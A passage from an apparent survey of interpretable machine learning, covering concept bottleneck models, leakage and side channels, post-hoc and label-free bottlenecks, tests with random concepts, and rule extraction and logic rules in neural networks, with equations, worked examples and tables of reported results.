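This design recovered the accuracy that narrow bottlenecks lose. On a face photograph task with 256 classes and only six concepts, it was about five percentage points more accurate than a network without concepts. It also responded well to interventions.

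The drawback is that the concept's name describes less of what the classifier receives, because the "yes" vector depends on the image. Two species with white wings might have the vectors (3, 1) and (3, −1), and the classifier could use the second number to tell them apart while the user sees "white wings: yes" for both. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that, among the vectors for "white wings", those for birds of the same species lay close together. This is leakage under the definition used here, although they regarded it as a richer form of the concept. On MPI3D, Almudévar and colleagues measured more withheld information in concept embeddings (43%) than in an ordinary network (35%).

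Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also trained a model on 28 of the 112 bird concepts, then predicted the other 84 from its vectors with an average accuracy of 94%. They took this as a sign of interpretable representations. Some of that accuracy must come from correlations between bird features, but it also means that the vectors could give the classifier information about many properties they aren't named after. According to the researchers, the model tolerated a few wrong corrections for a similar reason, because even the vector for the wrong answer carried information about the class.

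### Adding a side channel

A developer can also leave the named concepts narrow and give the classifier the missing information by another route. *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (2025) uses the name "concept sidechannel models" for all designs that predict the label from the concepts and some additional information. One such model, by Sawada and Nakamura, added 144 unlabelled units to the 112 bird concepts and reduced the species error rate from 19.9% to 17.7%, about the same as that of Koh and colleagues' ordinary network.

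Koh and colleagues had warned that a side channel makes it impossible to intervene cleanly on one concept, because the channel may also carry information about that concept. If an expert corrects "black wings" to "white wings", the channel may still carry information about black wings. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues confirmed the problem in 2022. Their bottlenecks with many unlabelled units were accurate, but correcting the named concepts had little effect.

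Havasi and colleagues, however, found that interventions on their side-channel models worked nearly as well as on models with complete concepts. Their channel consists of up to 100 yes/no values, and the classifier is trained on these together with the true concepts. This probably explains the difference, because a classifier that always receives correct concepts in training is likely to rely on them, and the channel only has to supply the information they lack.

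They also trained a small network to estimate the channel's values from the concepts alone. This allows the model to make a prediction without the information that only the channel has, at some cost in accuracy. Comparing predictions with and without it gives a completeness score:

$$C=\frac{I(y;\mathbf{c})}{I(y;\mathbf{c},x)}$$

The numerator is the information about the label in the concepts, and the denominator is the information about the label in the concepts and the input together. If the concepts provide 1.5 bits and both together provide 2, the score is 0.75. A low score indicates that important concepts are missing. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) limits the channel differently, by switching it off at random during training so that the model learns to favour the concepts. Users can also switch it off after training.

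### Is leakage always bad?

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that researchers should control leakage and stop trying to eliminate it. Real concept sets are nearly always incomplete, so a model without leakage will be inaccurate. Leakage is benign, on this account, if the model keeps the missing information separate from the part of the representation that an intervention changes. To encourage this, training adds the task loss that the model would have if every concept had its true value:

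$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{int}}=L_{\text{task}}\big(f(g(x\mid \mathbf{c}\ \text{set to its true values})),\,y\big)$$

The main test was bird species classification with only 22 concepts. A model with 500 additional unlabelled units identified the species correctly in 73.3% of cases, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained bottleneck. The two predicted the concepts about equally well. The new loss also made the large side-channel model respond well to interventions, which it had not done before.

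Espinosa Zarlenga then compared the five largest weights for each species in the two final classifiers. On average, 4.3 of the five belonged to the same concepts. Two independent bottlenecks with different random starting points shared 4.5, while a side-channel model without the new loss shared only 2.0 with the independent bottleneck. Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that, by the usual metrics, it is unclear in what sense the leaky model is less interpretable.

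This is strong evidence that leakage and effective interventions can coexist, which weakens a common argument against leakage. It is weaker evidence that the concepts explain the model's predictions. The five largest weights don't show how much the 500 unnamed units contribute together, and the gain of 26 points suggests that these units often determine the prediction. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that even a model without leakage explains its predictions only partially when concepts are missing. But with hard concepts, the displayed values fully determine the prediction, even when it is wrong. Missing concepts therefore limit that model's accuracy, whereas leakage limits how faithfully the displayed values explain what the model computed.

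*Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026), the most recent repair, is designed to make the side channel respond to corrections. It models the concepts and the channel's values with one joint normal distribution, which records how they vary together. When an expert changes a concept, the model also updates the related channel values. For instance, if a concept and a channel value each have a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is 0.5, raising the concept by 2 raises the expected channel value by 1. Correcting "black wings" would then also change what the channel carries about dark plumage. The expert still can't read the channel's values, because they have no names.

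## Concept bottlenecks added to a finished network

Training a concept bottleneck as Koh and colleagues did requires a label for every concept in every training example, which comes to 112 labels per photograph in the bird dataset. An organisation that already has a good classifier may lack these labels and not want to retrain its network. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, therefore added the bottleneck to a network that was already trained. They kept the backbone and replaced the classifier on top with a layer of concepts and a new classifier.

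### The algorithm

The method has four steps:

1. Freeze the backbone. For an image *x*, it outputs a vector *f*(*x*) of activations.
2. For each concept, run about 50 images that show it and 50 that don't through the backbone. A support vector machine, an algorithm that looks for the flat boundary that best separates two groups of points, then separates the two sets of activations. The vector **c**ᵢ at right angles to this boundary is the concept's direction.
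3. Project the activations of each training image onto every direction, which gives one score per concept.
4. Train a linear classifier that predicts the class from these scores, with a penalty that sets many of its weights to zero.

The score for concept *i* is

$$s_i(x)=\frac{f(x)\cdot\mathbf{c}_i}{\|\mathbf{c}_i\|^2}$$

If the activations are (3, 1) and the direction for "stripes" is (1, 1), the dot product is 4, the squared length of the direction is 2, and the score is 2. With *N* concepts and *K* classes, the last step minimises

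$$\mathbb{E}\big[L(\mathbf{W}\mathbf{s}(x)+\mathbf{b},\,y)\big]+\frac{\lambda}{NK}\big(\alpha\|\mathbf{W}\|_1+(1-\alpha)\|\mathbf{W}\|_2^2\big)$$

Here *L* is the classification loss, the two norms are the sum of the absolute weights and the sum of their squares, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Yuksekgonul and colleagues set α to 0.99, so almost the whole penalty falls on the absolute values, which produces the zero weights.

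The concept images can come from outside the task's dataset. For a classifier of skin lesions, the researchers learned eight concepts, such as "blue-whitish veil", from a separate collection of images. If the backbone is the image half of CLIP, they need no concept images. CLIP's text half turns a word such as "stripes" into a vector in the same space that can serve as the direction. They took the words from ConceptNet, a public database of general knowledge that records, for instance, that a cat has whiskers.

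The concept directions are much like the linear probes that Koh and colleagues tried on ordinary networks, but here users can correct one concept without changing the others, because the new classifier takes only the concept scores as input.

### Accuracy and the hybrid

The concepts may leave out information that the task needs. Yuksekgonul and colleagues therefore also built a hybrid, which adds a second linear classifier that works on the raw activations:

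$$\mathbf{z}(x)=\underbrace{\mathbf{W}\mathbf{s}(x)+\mathbf{b}}_{\text{concepts}}+\underbrace{\mathbf{R}f(x)+\mathbf{b}_r}_{\text{residual}}$$

The concept part was trained first and then held fixed while the residual was fitted to the remaining errors. The table gives accuracy for the CIFAR and bird tasks, and different scores with a maximum of 1 for the other tasks.

| Task | Original model | Bottleneck | Hybrid |
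|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, photographs in 10 classes | 0.888 | 0.777 | 0.871 |
| CIFAR-100, photographs in 100 classes | 0.701 | 0.520 | 0.680 |
| COCO-Stuff, objects in scenes | 0.770 | 0.741 | 0.768 |
| Birds | 0.612 | 0.588 | 0.610 |
| HAM10000, skin lesions | 0.963 | 0.947 | 0.962 |
| ISIC, skin lesions | 0.821 | 0.736 | 0.801 |

The bottleneck lost 11 points on CIFAR-10 and more than 8 on ISIC, so the paper is generous in describing it as comparable to the original everywhere except on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-100 it had 170 general concepts, such as "snow" and "stripes", which are probably too coarse to tell 100 classes apart. With 527 concepts from ConceptNet and CLIP's text vectors, accuracy rose to 0.600. Only the bird and HAM10000 rows start from a finished classifier. In the others, the "original model" is a new linear classifier on a frozen backbone.

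A bottleneck trained with full concept labels on the same frozen backbone did somewhat better on the bird images, at 0.629. It needed about 20 times as many annotations to match the post-hoc version.

The hybrid's accuracy is weak evidence that its concepts are good, because the residual lets information bypass them. The concept part and the residual are both linear in the activations, so their sum is also a linear classifier on the activations. If the original model's classifier was linear too, a residual equal to the original logits minus the concept part's output would restore the original model exactly, whatever the concepts are.

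Yuksekgonul and colleagues checked how the residual behaves on the two CIFAR tasks. It mostly changed predictions the bottleneck was unsure about, and the researchers report that these changes corrected mistakes. But the residual raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 by 16 points, so it corrected the answer for at least 16% of the images, and the displayed concepts don't explain those corrected answers. The researchers acknowledge that the residual may dominate when the concepts are insufficient.

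### Editing the classifier

Correcting a concept score fixes one prediction, but Yuksekgonul and colleagues wanted to let users fix the model's behaviour on all inputs by changing the classifier's weights. They built ten scenarios, each with a misleading cue. In one, every training photograph of a table also contained a dog, and the test photographs of tables contained no dogs. A user who sees a large weight from "dog" to "table" can set it to zero.

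Zeroing the weight raised average accuracy only from 65.6% to 68.6%. Rescaling the class's remaining positive weights to restore the original total raised it to 75.0%. For example, if the weights are 3, 1 and 1 and the editor removes the 3, the others become 2.5 each. A bottleneck trained further on images without the cue reached 85.9%. Editing the hybrid helped less, raising accuracy from 65.7% to 71.3%, presumably because its residual still carried information about dogs.

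In these scenarios the editor knew which concept was misleading. In another study, 30 machine-learning practitioners and researchers saw only the ten concepts with the largest weights for a class and chose which to delete. They took about 34 seconds per scenario and removed between three and four concepts. Average accuracy on the affected class rose from 62.0% to 71.9%, while deleting the same number of concepts at random lowered it to 60.4%. Accuracy over all classes rose less. In the hybrid's keyboard scenario, it rose from 76% to 81% over the five classes, while accuracy on keyboards rose from 52% to 79%.

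The effect of editing may not be robust. In *[Re] On the Reproducibility of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Midavaine, Cánez Ildefonso and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiments and confirmed that the method roughly preserves performance and works without labelled concepts, but they could not reproduce the editing results. Editing is also limited to the existing concepts, because users can't freely change the concept set without training a new model (Tan et al., 2024, *Explain via Any Concept*).

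### What is post-hoc about it

The backbone is unchanged, and a separate procedure finds the concept directions after training. If a developer displayed the concept scores next to the original classifier's prediction, the scores would be an ordinary post-hoc explanation.

The new classifier makes the modified model's predictions, and its weights describe only that model. Its accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 18 percentage points lower than the original's, so the two models must disagree on at least 18% of the images. A large weight on "blue-whitish veil", for example, doesn't show that the original model used that feature.

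The method's name therefore combines two things that the literature usually keeps apart. Schwalbe's (2022) review of methods that link concepts to activations, *Concept Embedding Analysis*, describes concept bottlenecks as a step away from post-hoc explanation. Researchers have since used the word "post-hoc" for other retrofits. In *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Hoffmann, Laguna and colleagues (2025) take a model that already has a bottleneck and add a component that represents how its concepts depend on each other. They use "post-hoc" to mean only that they didn't retrain the whole model.

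### Bottlenecks without concept labels

Most later variants keep this structure and change where the concept directions come from. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (Rocchi, Fel and Franchi, 2025) describes all these variants as one linear layer on the activations followed by a linear classifier. The directions may come from a bank of labelled images, a language model's list of concepts, or patterns that an algorithm finds in the activations.

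In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) automated the choice of concepts. They prompted GPT-3, a language model, to list the most important features for recognising each class, the things commonly seen around it, and the broader categories it belongs to. A program then deleted phrases that were too long, too close to a class name, too close to one another, or absent from the training images.

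CLIP supplied the training targets. For every training image and every concept, it gave a number for how well the picture matches the phrase. A new layer on the frozen backbone then learned to reproduce these numbers. If **q** holds a unit's values over all training images and **p** holds CLIP's scores for its concept, both rescaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, training maximised

$$\text{sim}(\mathbf{q},\mathbf{p})=\frac{\mathbf{q}^3\cdot\mathbf{p}^3}{\|\mathbf{q}^3\|\,\|\mathbf{p}^3\|}$$

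where the cubes apply to each number separately. Cubing turns values of 2 and 0.5 into 8 and 0.125, so the images that match a concept best count far more than the rest. The program dropped units whose similarity stayed below 0.45, and the final classifier kept 25 to 35 non-zero weights per class. Because CLIP only provides targets, the backbone can be any image network.

| Accuracy (%) | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Birds | Places365 | ImageNet |
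|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 88.8 | 70.1 | 76.7 | 48.6 | 76.1 |
| Original backbone, sparse classifier | 83.0 | 58.3 | 76.0 | 38.5 | 74.4 |
| Label-free bottleneck | 86.4 | 65.1 | 74.3 | 43.7 | 72.0 |

This was the first concept bottleneck for a dataset as large as ImageNet, and it took only hours to build. The comparison with the earlier post-hoc bottleneck needs correcting, because Oikarinen and colleagues give that method's accuracy on CIFAR-100 as 43.2%, or 56.0% with CLIP concepts, while the paper that introduced it reports 52.0% and 60.0%.

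A list of concepts from a language model can include things that no photograph shows, such as "loud music". CLIP's scores also don't reliably indicate what is in a picture. *Improving Concept Alignment in Vision-Language Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measured their accuracy at 24% on 312 difficult concepts, 49% on 85 of medium difficulty and 59% on 18 easy ones.

*VLG-CBM* (Srivastava, Yan and Weng, 2024) replaced CLIP's scores with the output of Grounding DINO, a detector that draws boxes around objects described in words. The method labels a concept as present in an image if the detector finds it with enough confidence, and drops concepts that the detector never finds. Users can inspect the boxes, which makes wrong labels easier to spot.

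### Starting from the activations

A list written in advance may also miss distinctions that the backbone makes. *Concepts from Representations* (Gong, Zhang and Dou, 2026) therefore started with the activations of CLIP's image encoder and used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. For each feature, a multimodal language model described the images that activated it most, summarised the descriptions as candidate concepts, and gave low scores to concepts that were not visible or that described only the background. A selection algorithm then repeatedly added the concept that most improved the reconstruction of the activations.

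For a new image, the method approximates the activations as a weighted sum of the concepts' text vectors **t**ⱼ, with only a few non-zero weights *a*ⱼ, and discards the rest. If **v**ₖ holds the classifier's weights for class *k*, the logit is

$$z_k=b_k+\mathbf{v}_k\cdot\sum_j a_j\mathbf{t}_j=b_k+\sum_j a_j\,(\mathbf{v}_k\cdot\mathbf{t}_j)$$

Each concept thus contributes its weight times a fixed number for the class, and no residual reaches the classifier. Average accuracy across 11 datasets was 86.97%, compared with 87.38% for a linear classifier on the full activations. The gap was larger on skin lesions, at 1.8 points.

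This nearly removes the loss of accuracy that had motivated the hybrid. But the selection algorithm chooses concepts for how well they reconstruct the activations, so accuracy should be high whether or not the names are right. Byrman et al. (2025), in *Revisiting Discover-Then-Name Concept Bottleneck Models*, found that many active units did not match their assigned concepts in a related design, which also discovers features before naming them. A better naming method made the concepts more interpretable in a user study but slightly lowered accuracy.

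### Random concepts

In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) tested whether accuracy depends on what the concepts mean. They filled the concept layer with random numbers and trained only the final classifier. Its accuracy rose with the number of random concepts and approached that of a classifier without a bottleneck. Bottlenecks with real concepts, including label-free ones and those based on Grounding DINO, were only marginally more accurate than those with the same number of random concepts. This held for photographs of birds and for both CIFAR datasets.

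A small example shows why. Suppose the backbone has two activations, *a*₁ and *a*₂, and the original classifier computes the logit *a*₁ − *a*₂. A developer invents two concepts with arbitrary directions and calls them "furry" and "striped":

$$s_{\text{furry}}=a_1+2a_2,\qquad s_{\text{striped}}=3a_1-a_2$$

Solving these equations gives *a*₁ = (*s*_furry + 2*s*_striped)/7 and *a*₂ = (3*s*_furry − *s*_striped)/7. The original logit is therefore

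$$a_1-a_2=\frac{-2\,s_{\text{furry}}+3\,s_{\text{striped}}}{7}$$

For the activations (2, 1), the scores are 4 and 5, and the formula gives (−8 + 15)/7 = 1, as it should. A new classifier with weights −2/7 and 3/7 makes the same predictions as the original. A user would read these weights as evidence that stripes count for the class and fur counts against it, although the names mean nothing.

Srivastava and colleagues proved the general case. Let **w** be the weights of any linear classifier on *d* activations and *k* the number of random concepts. The average squared error of the best copy that sees only the concept scores is at most

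$$\lambda_{\max}\Big(1-\frac{k}{d}\Big)\|\mathbf{w}\|^2\quad\text{for } k<d,\qquad\text{and } 0\ \text{for } k\ge d$$

where λ_max measures how much the activations vary in their most variable direction. The label-free ImageNet model has 4,505 concepts on a backbone with 2,048 activations, so random concepts would be more than enough for an exact copy if the classifier could use all of them.

Fewer concepts are enough if the activations don't vary freely. If *a*₂ were always twice *a*₁ in the example, then "furry" alone would equal 5*a*₁, and the logit would be −*s*_furry/5. Schmalwasser and colleagues show that when the activations lie in a flat subspace of *m* dimensions, a classifier can reconstruct them exactly from *m* random concepts. Let **P** hold the random directions, let the columns of **U** span the subspace, and let **W**_g be the original classifier's weights. For scores **s**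 = **Pa**, the copy is

$$\mathbf{z}=\mathbf{W}_g\,\mathbf{U}(\mathbf{P}\mathbf{U})^{+}\,\mathbf{s}$$

where the plus sign marks a pseudoinverse, which solves the equations as in the example. For a curved surface the number of random concepts still depends mainly on *m*, but recovering the activations may take a more flexible classifier than a linear one. Real activations only approximately satisfy these assumptions. The experiments support the explanation all the same, because a linear decoder reconstructed the activations more accurately as the number of random concepts grew.

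Limiting how many concepts each class can use makes reconstruction harder. Srivastava and colleagues propose comparing bottlenecks at the same "number of effective concepts", the average number of non-zero weights per class. With five concepts per class, their design beat earlier ones by 4 to 51 percentage points. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) splits the classification into a tree of smaller decisions, each with its own concepts. Its analysis implies that random concepts would have to suffice at every branching point, which multiplies the number needed. Both methods make it harder to score well with meaningless concepts, but neither checks whether a concept matches its name.

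### Two ways for a concept to go wrong

Schmalwasser and colleagues examined the concept layer separately from the classifier. They call the layer faithful if it predicts the true concepts as well as possible on images from the task. This differs from faithfulness to the model's computation, because a classifier may use a score called "striped" even if the score has little to do with stripes.

One source of error is a mismatch between the concept images and the task. A direction that separates striped fabrics from plain ones may not separate striped birds from plain ones. A result from the theory of learning across datasets bounds the error on the task:

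$$\text{error}_{\text{task}}\ \le\ \text{error}_{\text{concept images}}+\tfrac12 D+\text{smaller terms},\qquad D\approx 2(1-2\varepsilon)$$

Here ε is the error rate of a simple classifier that distinguishes the two sets of images by their activations. *D* ranges from 0, when the classifier does no better than guessing (ε = 0.5), to 2, when it is always right and the bound allows any error. A large *D* is therefore a warning, not proof, of a bad concept. In the experiments, *D* correlated strongly with the additional error on the task, above 0.9 on artificial images and above 0.85 for birds with concepts from a general image collection. A developer can compute *D* without any concept labels for the task.

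The other source is wrong labels from a model such as CLIP or Grounding DINO. For the usual linear concept layers, training on these labels gives the same result as training on true ones if, for every activation *f*ⱼ,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\tilde c(x)-c^*(x))\,f_j(x)\big]=0$$

where *c̃* is the label from the model and *c** is the true one. Suppose one activation is 1 for photographs with water and 0 for the others, and 40 of 100 photographs show water. If ten of these also show a boat but the labelling model calls all 40 "boat", the average is 30/100 = 0.3, and the unit learns to detect water. If the model instead misses five boats and invents five others among the same photographs, the errors cancel and the average is 0. The number of wrong labels therefore matters less than whether they follow something that the backbone represents.

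### Testing the concepts with a fixed rule

Schmalwasser and colleagues tested whether a trained classifier hides such errors, using artificial images of simple objects on a white background. Each object's class is the combination of its shape, colour and texture, such as "red striped square", so the correct rule from concepts to classes is known. They compared a trained classifier with one that applies this rule to the concept scores. Guessing among the 36 classes gives an accuracy of about 0.03.

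| Source of the concepts | Concept accuracy on the task | Trained classifier | Fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images from the task | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Several objects, all with the concept | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Several objects, at least one with the concept | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Dissimilar images, such as abstract patterns | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| True labels with 25% random errors | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
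| CLIP labels | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.54 |
| Labels from DINOv3, another image model | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Grounding DINO labels | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.04 |

The trained classifier was almost perfect in every row, so its accuracy could not be used to tell which concept layers were sound. The fixed rule was right only 21% of the time with concepts learned from dissimilar images, and was barely more accurate than guessing with Grounding DINO's labels.

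Concept accuracy was not a reliable warning either. The Grounding DINO bottleneck averaged 0.85, probably because any one concept is absent from most images, so a unit that nearly always predicts "absent" is usually right. The rule, however, requires the correct shape, colour and texture at once.

The gap between 1.00 and 0.21 shows that a user who takes the scores at face value would usually identify the wrong object. It doesn't measure how much of the decision depends on information other than the concepts, because the fixed rule fails even when a score is only shifted by a constant, which a trained classifier can legitimately correct for.

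The proposed measure of systematic label errors, the average correlation between errors and activations, did less well than the test itself. The average correlation was 0.142 for Grounding DINO, 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3, so Schmalwasser and colleagues prefer Grounding DINO as the labelling model by this criterion. But Grounding DINO had by far the worst result under the fixed rule.

These figures show that a retrofitted bottleneck can classify perfectly with concepts that are nearly useless as explanations, but not how often this happens in practice. Grounding DINO learned from natural photographs and had trouble finding geometric shapes on a white background, so it would probably score much better than 0.04 on familiar images. The backbone was also a small five-layer network. And the test needs a task in which the concepts determine the class exactly, which they rarely do for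 photographs or medical images.

The evidence from real photographs is less direct but supports the same conclusion. For the first 50 bird concepts, the errors of all three labelling models correlated with the backbone's activations, while random errors did not. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) replaced every predicted concept with its true value in several bottlenecks for the CIFAR datasets. Accuracy rose for the designs that pass on yes/no concepts or model how concepts depend on each other, but it fell sharply for the label-free bottleneck, which is a sign of leakage.

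## Rules attached to a neural network

In a concept bottleneck, the classifier receives named properties but usually combines them in a weighted sum. A rule states the combination in words, such as "if the bird has black wings and is large, it is a raven". Researchers have joined rules to neural networks in several ways. The rules may look alike to a user, but how they relate to the prediction depends on where they are when the finished model runs.

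| How the rules are joined to the network | What computes the prediction | What the rules are |
|---|---|---|
| Extracted after training | The original network | A description, usually approximate |
| Used during training only | The trained network, without the rules | A training goal that the network may not have met |
| Built in as layers | The rules, if the model runs in its yes/no form | The reason for the prediction |
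| Combined with a black box | The rules for some inputs, the black box for the others | The reason for the inputs they decide |

### Extracting rules from a trained network

The simplest way to extract rules is to run the network on many inputs, record its predictions and train a decision tree to reproduce them. A decision tree applies a series of tests to the input, and each path from the first test to a prediction is a rule. This approach ignores what happens inside the network.

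DeepRED uses the hidden layers as well. *Rule Extraction Algorithm for Deep Neural Networks* (2016), a review, describes it as a divide-and-conquer method that explains each layer in terms of the one before it. It works backwards from the output:

1. A decision tree predicts the class from the activations of the last hidden layer. This might give the rule "if *h*₁ > 0.5 and *h*₂ ≤ 0.3, the bird is a raven".
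2. For each condition, such as *h*₁ > 0.5, another tree predicts from the previous layer whether the condition holds.
3. The program substitutes the new rules for the conditions and repeats the process until only inputs are left.

The number of rules can grow quickly. If a rule has four conditions and the previous layer can satisfy each in three ways, that one rule becomes 3⁴ = 81 rules. If each of those also has four such conditions, the next layer brings the total to 6,561.

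Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik (2021), in *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks*, avoided this growth with a method called ECLAIRE. It learns rules that lead from each hidden layer to the network's prediction, then looks for inputs that make the whole "if" part of each rule true. If the inputs can satisfy a rule's four conditions together in three ways, that rule becomes three rules. ECLAIRE then chooses the class by a vote among the rules from all layers.

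The standard measure of success is fidelity, which *Enhancing Decision Tree based Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks through L1-Orthogonal Regularization* (2019) defines as the percentage of test examples on which the extracted model and the network agree:

$$\text{fidelity}=\frac{\text{examples on which rules and network agree}}{\text{all test examples}}$$

Fidelity differs from accuracy. Suppose a network and a set of rules each classify 90 of 100 patients correctly as ill or healthy. If they misclassify different patients, they disagree on 20 of the 100, so the fidelity is only 80%.

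The table gives the fidelity, in percent, that Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues measured, with the average number of rules in brackets. The DeepRED column is for a version with a newer tree algorithm.

| Task | Tree trained on the network's predictions | DeepRED | ECLAIRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial task | 53.0 (1) | 88.1 (9,150) | 91.4 (87) |
| Breast cancer, molecular subtype | 93.0 (22) | 92.3 (4,141) | 94.7 (48) |
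| Breast cancer, tissue type | 89.3 (13) | 89.3 (599) | 89.4 (30) |
| Particle physics, MAGIC | 85.4 (58) | 81.0 (5,143) | 87.4 (396) |
| Particle physics, MiniBooNE | 94.1 (151) | 86.4 (263) | 94.6 (1,485) |
| Letters of the alphabet | 60.3 (468) | 4.1 (16,203) | 55.7 (1,219) |

Looking inside the network helped most on the artificial task. Only the first two of its ten inputs matter, and the label is "yes" if exactly one of them is above one half, so a tree that splits on one input at a time has no useful first split. On the real data, the simple tree was usually within two points of ECLAIRE with far fewer rules, and it did better than ECLAIRE on letters.

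High fidelity is also less impressive when one class dominates. In the tissue-type task, 91.3% of samples belong to one class, so a rule that always predicts that class would probably have a fidelity close to the 89% in the table.

Rules can also match a network's answers without reflecting its reasons. On the artificial task, DeepRED's rules matched the network 88% of the time, but a large share of them depended heavily on the eight irrelevant inputs. ECLAIRE's rules rarely included those inputs. The network was right on 96.6% of the test examples, so it had probably learned to rely mainly on the two relevant inputs. Rudin raised the same problem about the COMPAS analysis.

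Rule extraction can be exact. *NN2Rules* (2022) converts an entire network into a list of rules whose fidelity is 100% by construction. Readers can use the list to work out correctly what the network would predict for a different input, even though the network doesn't use the rules to make its predictions. Because the full list is long, *NN2Rules* also offers a shortened version, which is no longer perfectly faithful.

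### Rules used only during training

A developer may already know a useful rule and want the network to follow it. Hu, Ma and colleagues (2016), in *Harnessing Deep Neural Networks with Logic Rules*, did this with a "teacher" and a "student". The student is an ordinary network that gives each label *y* a probability *p*. The teacher is the student's own prediction after a correction for the rules:

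$$q(y\mid x)\ \propto\ p(y\mid x)\,\exp\Big(-\sum_l C\lambda_l\,\big(1-r_l(x,y)\big)\Big)$$

Here *r*ₗ is the degree, from 0 to 1, to which label *y* satisfies rule *l*. λₗ sets the strength of rule *l*, and *C* sets the strength of all the rules together. ∝ means the results still have to be divided by their sum so that they add up to 1.

Suppose the student assigns a film review probabilities of 0.6 for "positive" and 0.4 for "negative", and one rule with *Cλ* = 1 requires "negative". The negative label satisfies the rule and keeps its 0.4, while the positive label violates it and falls to 0.6 · *e*⁻¹ ≈ 0.22. Dividing by the sum gives the teacher a probability of 0.4/0.62 ≈ 0.64 for "negative". With *Cλ* = 6, the strength used in the experiments, this probability would be more than 0.99.

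The rule that Hu and colleagues tested on reviews is less absolute. In a sentence of the form "A but B", the whole sentence should have the same sentiment as B, which the network judges. If the network gives "the plot is dull" a probability of 0.1 for "positive", their formula sets *r* to 0.55 for a positive label on the whole sentence and to 0.95 for a negative one. With *Cλ* = 6 and the same starting probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the teacher's probability for "negative" is 0.88. So even the teacher's rule explains only how the parts of a sentence combine, and the network's judgement of each part remains opaque.

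The student then learns from the true labels and the teacher's predictions together:

$$\mathcal{L}=(1-\pi)\,\ell(\text{true label})+\pi\,\ell(\text{teacher's prediction})$$

Each ℓ measures how far the student's output is from its target. The share π starts at zero and rises during training, because the teacher is built from the student, which performs poorly at first. After training, developers can use either the teacher, which applies the rule to every new sentence, or the student, which does not contain the rule.

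Hu and colleagues reported that the student was 1.6 percentage points more accurate than an ordinary network. But results on this small dataset vary a lot with the random starting point. In *Revisiting the Importance of Encoding Logic Rules in Sentiment Classification*, Krishna, Jyothi and Iyyer (2018) repeated the experiment 100 times with the original code. The table shows accuracy in percent.

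| Model | Hu and colleagues | Average of 100 runs | Average on "A but B" sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 87.2 | 87.7 | 80.3 |
| Student | 88.8 | 88.0 | 82.2 |
| Ordinary network, rule applied at prediction | 87.9 | 88.7 | 89.6 |
| Student, rule applied at prediction (teacher) | 89.3 | 88.8 | 89.1 |

Learning from the teacher added only 0.3 points on average. Applying the rule at prediction added about one point overall and nine on the sentences it covers, even for a network trained without the rule.

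Krishna and colleagues also measured how much the rule would change each model's predictions on these sentences, on a scale where 0 means no change. The average was 0.27 for the ordinary network and 0.26 for the student, so training had barely brought the student closer to the rule. The average was 0.13 for a network without any rule but with better word vectors, which depend on the surrounding sentence. The "but" rule therefore explains this other network's predictions better than it explains the student's.

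The rule isn't always right, either. Nine people rated the sentiment of each sentence, and applying the rule lowered accuracy on the sentences whose sentiment was clearest to them. It helped mainly on ambiguous ones.

Hu and colleagues found a similar gap between teacher and student in their second task, finding names of people and organisations in text. The rules for this task exclude impossible sequences of tags, such as the start of a person's name followed by the middle of an organisation's. They raised the F1 score from 89.6 to 89.8 for the student and to 91.1 for the teacher. Hu and colleagues attribute the difference to the links between neighbouring words, which the teacher can use when it tags a whole sentence.

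Di Marino, Bevilacqua and colleagues (2025), in *Ante-Hoc Methods for Interpretable Deep Models*, call interpretability "weak" if the interpretable component affects the output only indirectly, for instance through the training loss, and "strong" if it helps to produce the output. By this definition, the student is weakly interpretable and the teacher strongly interpretable. The student's results suggest that weak interpretability can amount to very little. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues had classed networks constrained by logical statements as post-hoc explanation, which fits no better, since the rule acts before training is finished.

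The teaching can also go in the opposite direction. *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026) trains a network of logical operations, the student, to match the probabilities produced by an ordinary network, the teacher. These probabilities contain more information than the labels because they also show which wrong answers the teacher gave higher probabilities. The logic determines the student's predictions but only describes the teacher's.

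### Layers made of rules

A network can also be built with rules as its units. Such a network is hard to train because a rule either holds or doesn't, so a tiny change to it usually leaves the output unchanged and gives the training algorithm no direction in which to improve.

The Rule-based Representation Learner, which Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Scalable Rule-Based Representation Learning for Interpretable Classification*, therefore has a soft and a hard version of each rule. The soft version of "and" is

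$$\text{AND}(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{w})=\prod_j\big(1-w_j(1-h_j)\big)$$

where *h*ⱼ is 1 if condition *j* holds and 0 if it doesn't, and *w*ⱼ is a weight between 0 and 1. A condition with weight 0 has no effect. A condition with weight 1 makes the whole product zero if it fails.

Suppose a bank wants to predict which customers will open a savings account, and a unit has weights of 0.9 for "over 36", 0.8 for "married" and 0.2 for "contacted by telephone". For a married 40-year-old whom the bank contacted in another way, the soft value is 1 · 1 · (1 − 0.2) = 0.8. To get a readable rule, the program sets weights above 0.5 to 1 and the others to 0. The resulting rule is "over 36 and married", which has the value 1 (true) for this customer.

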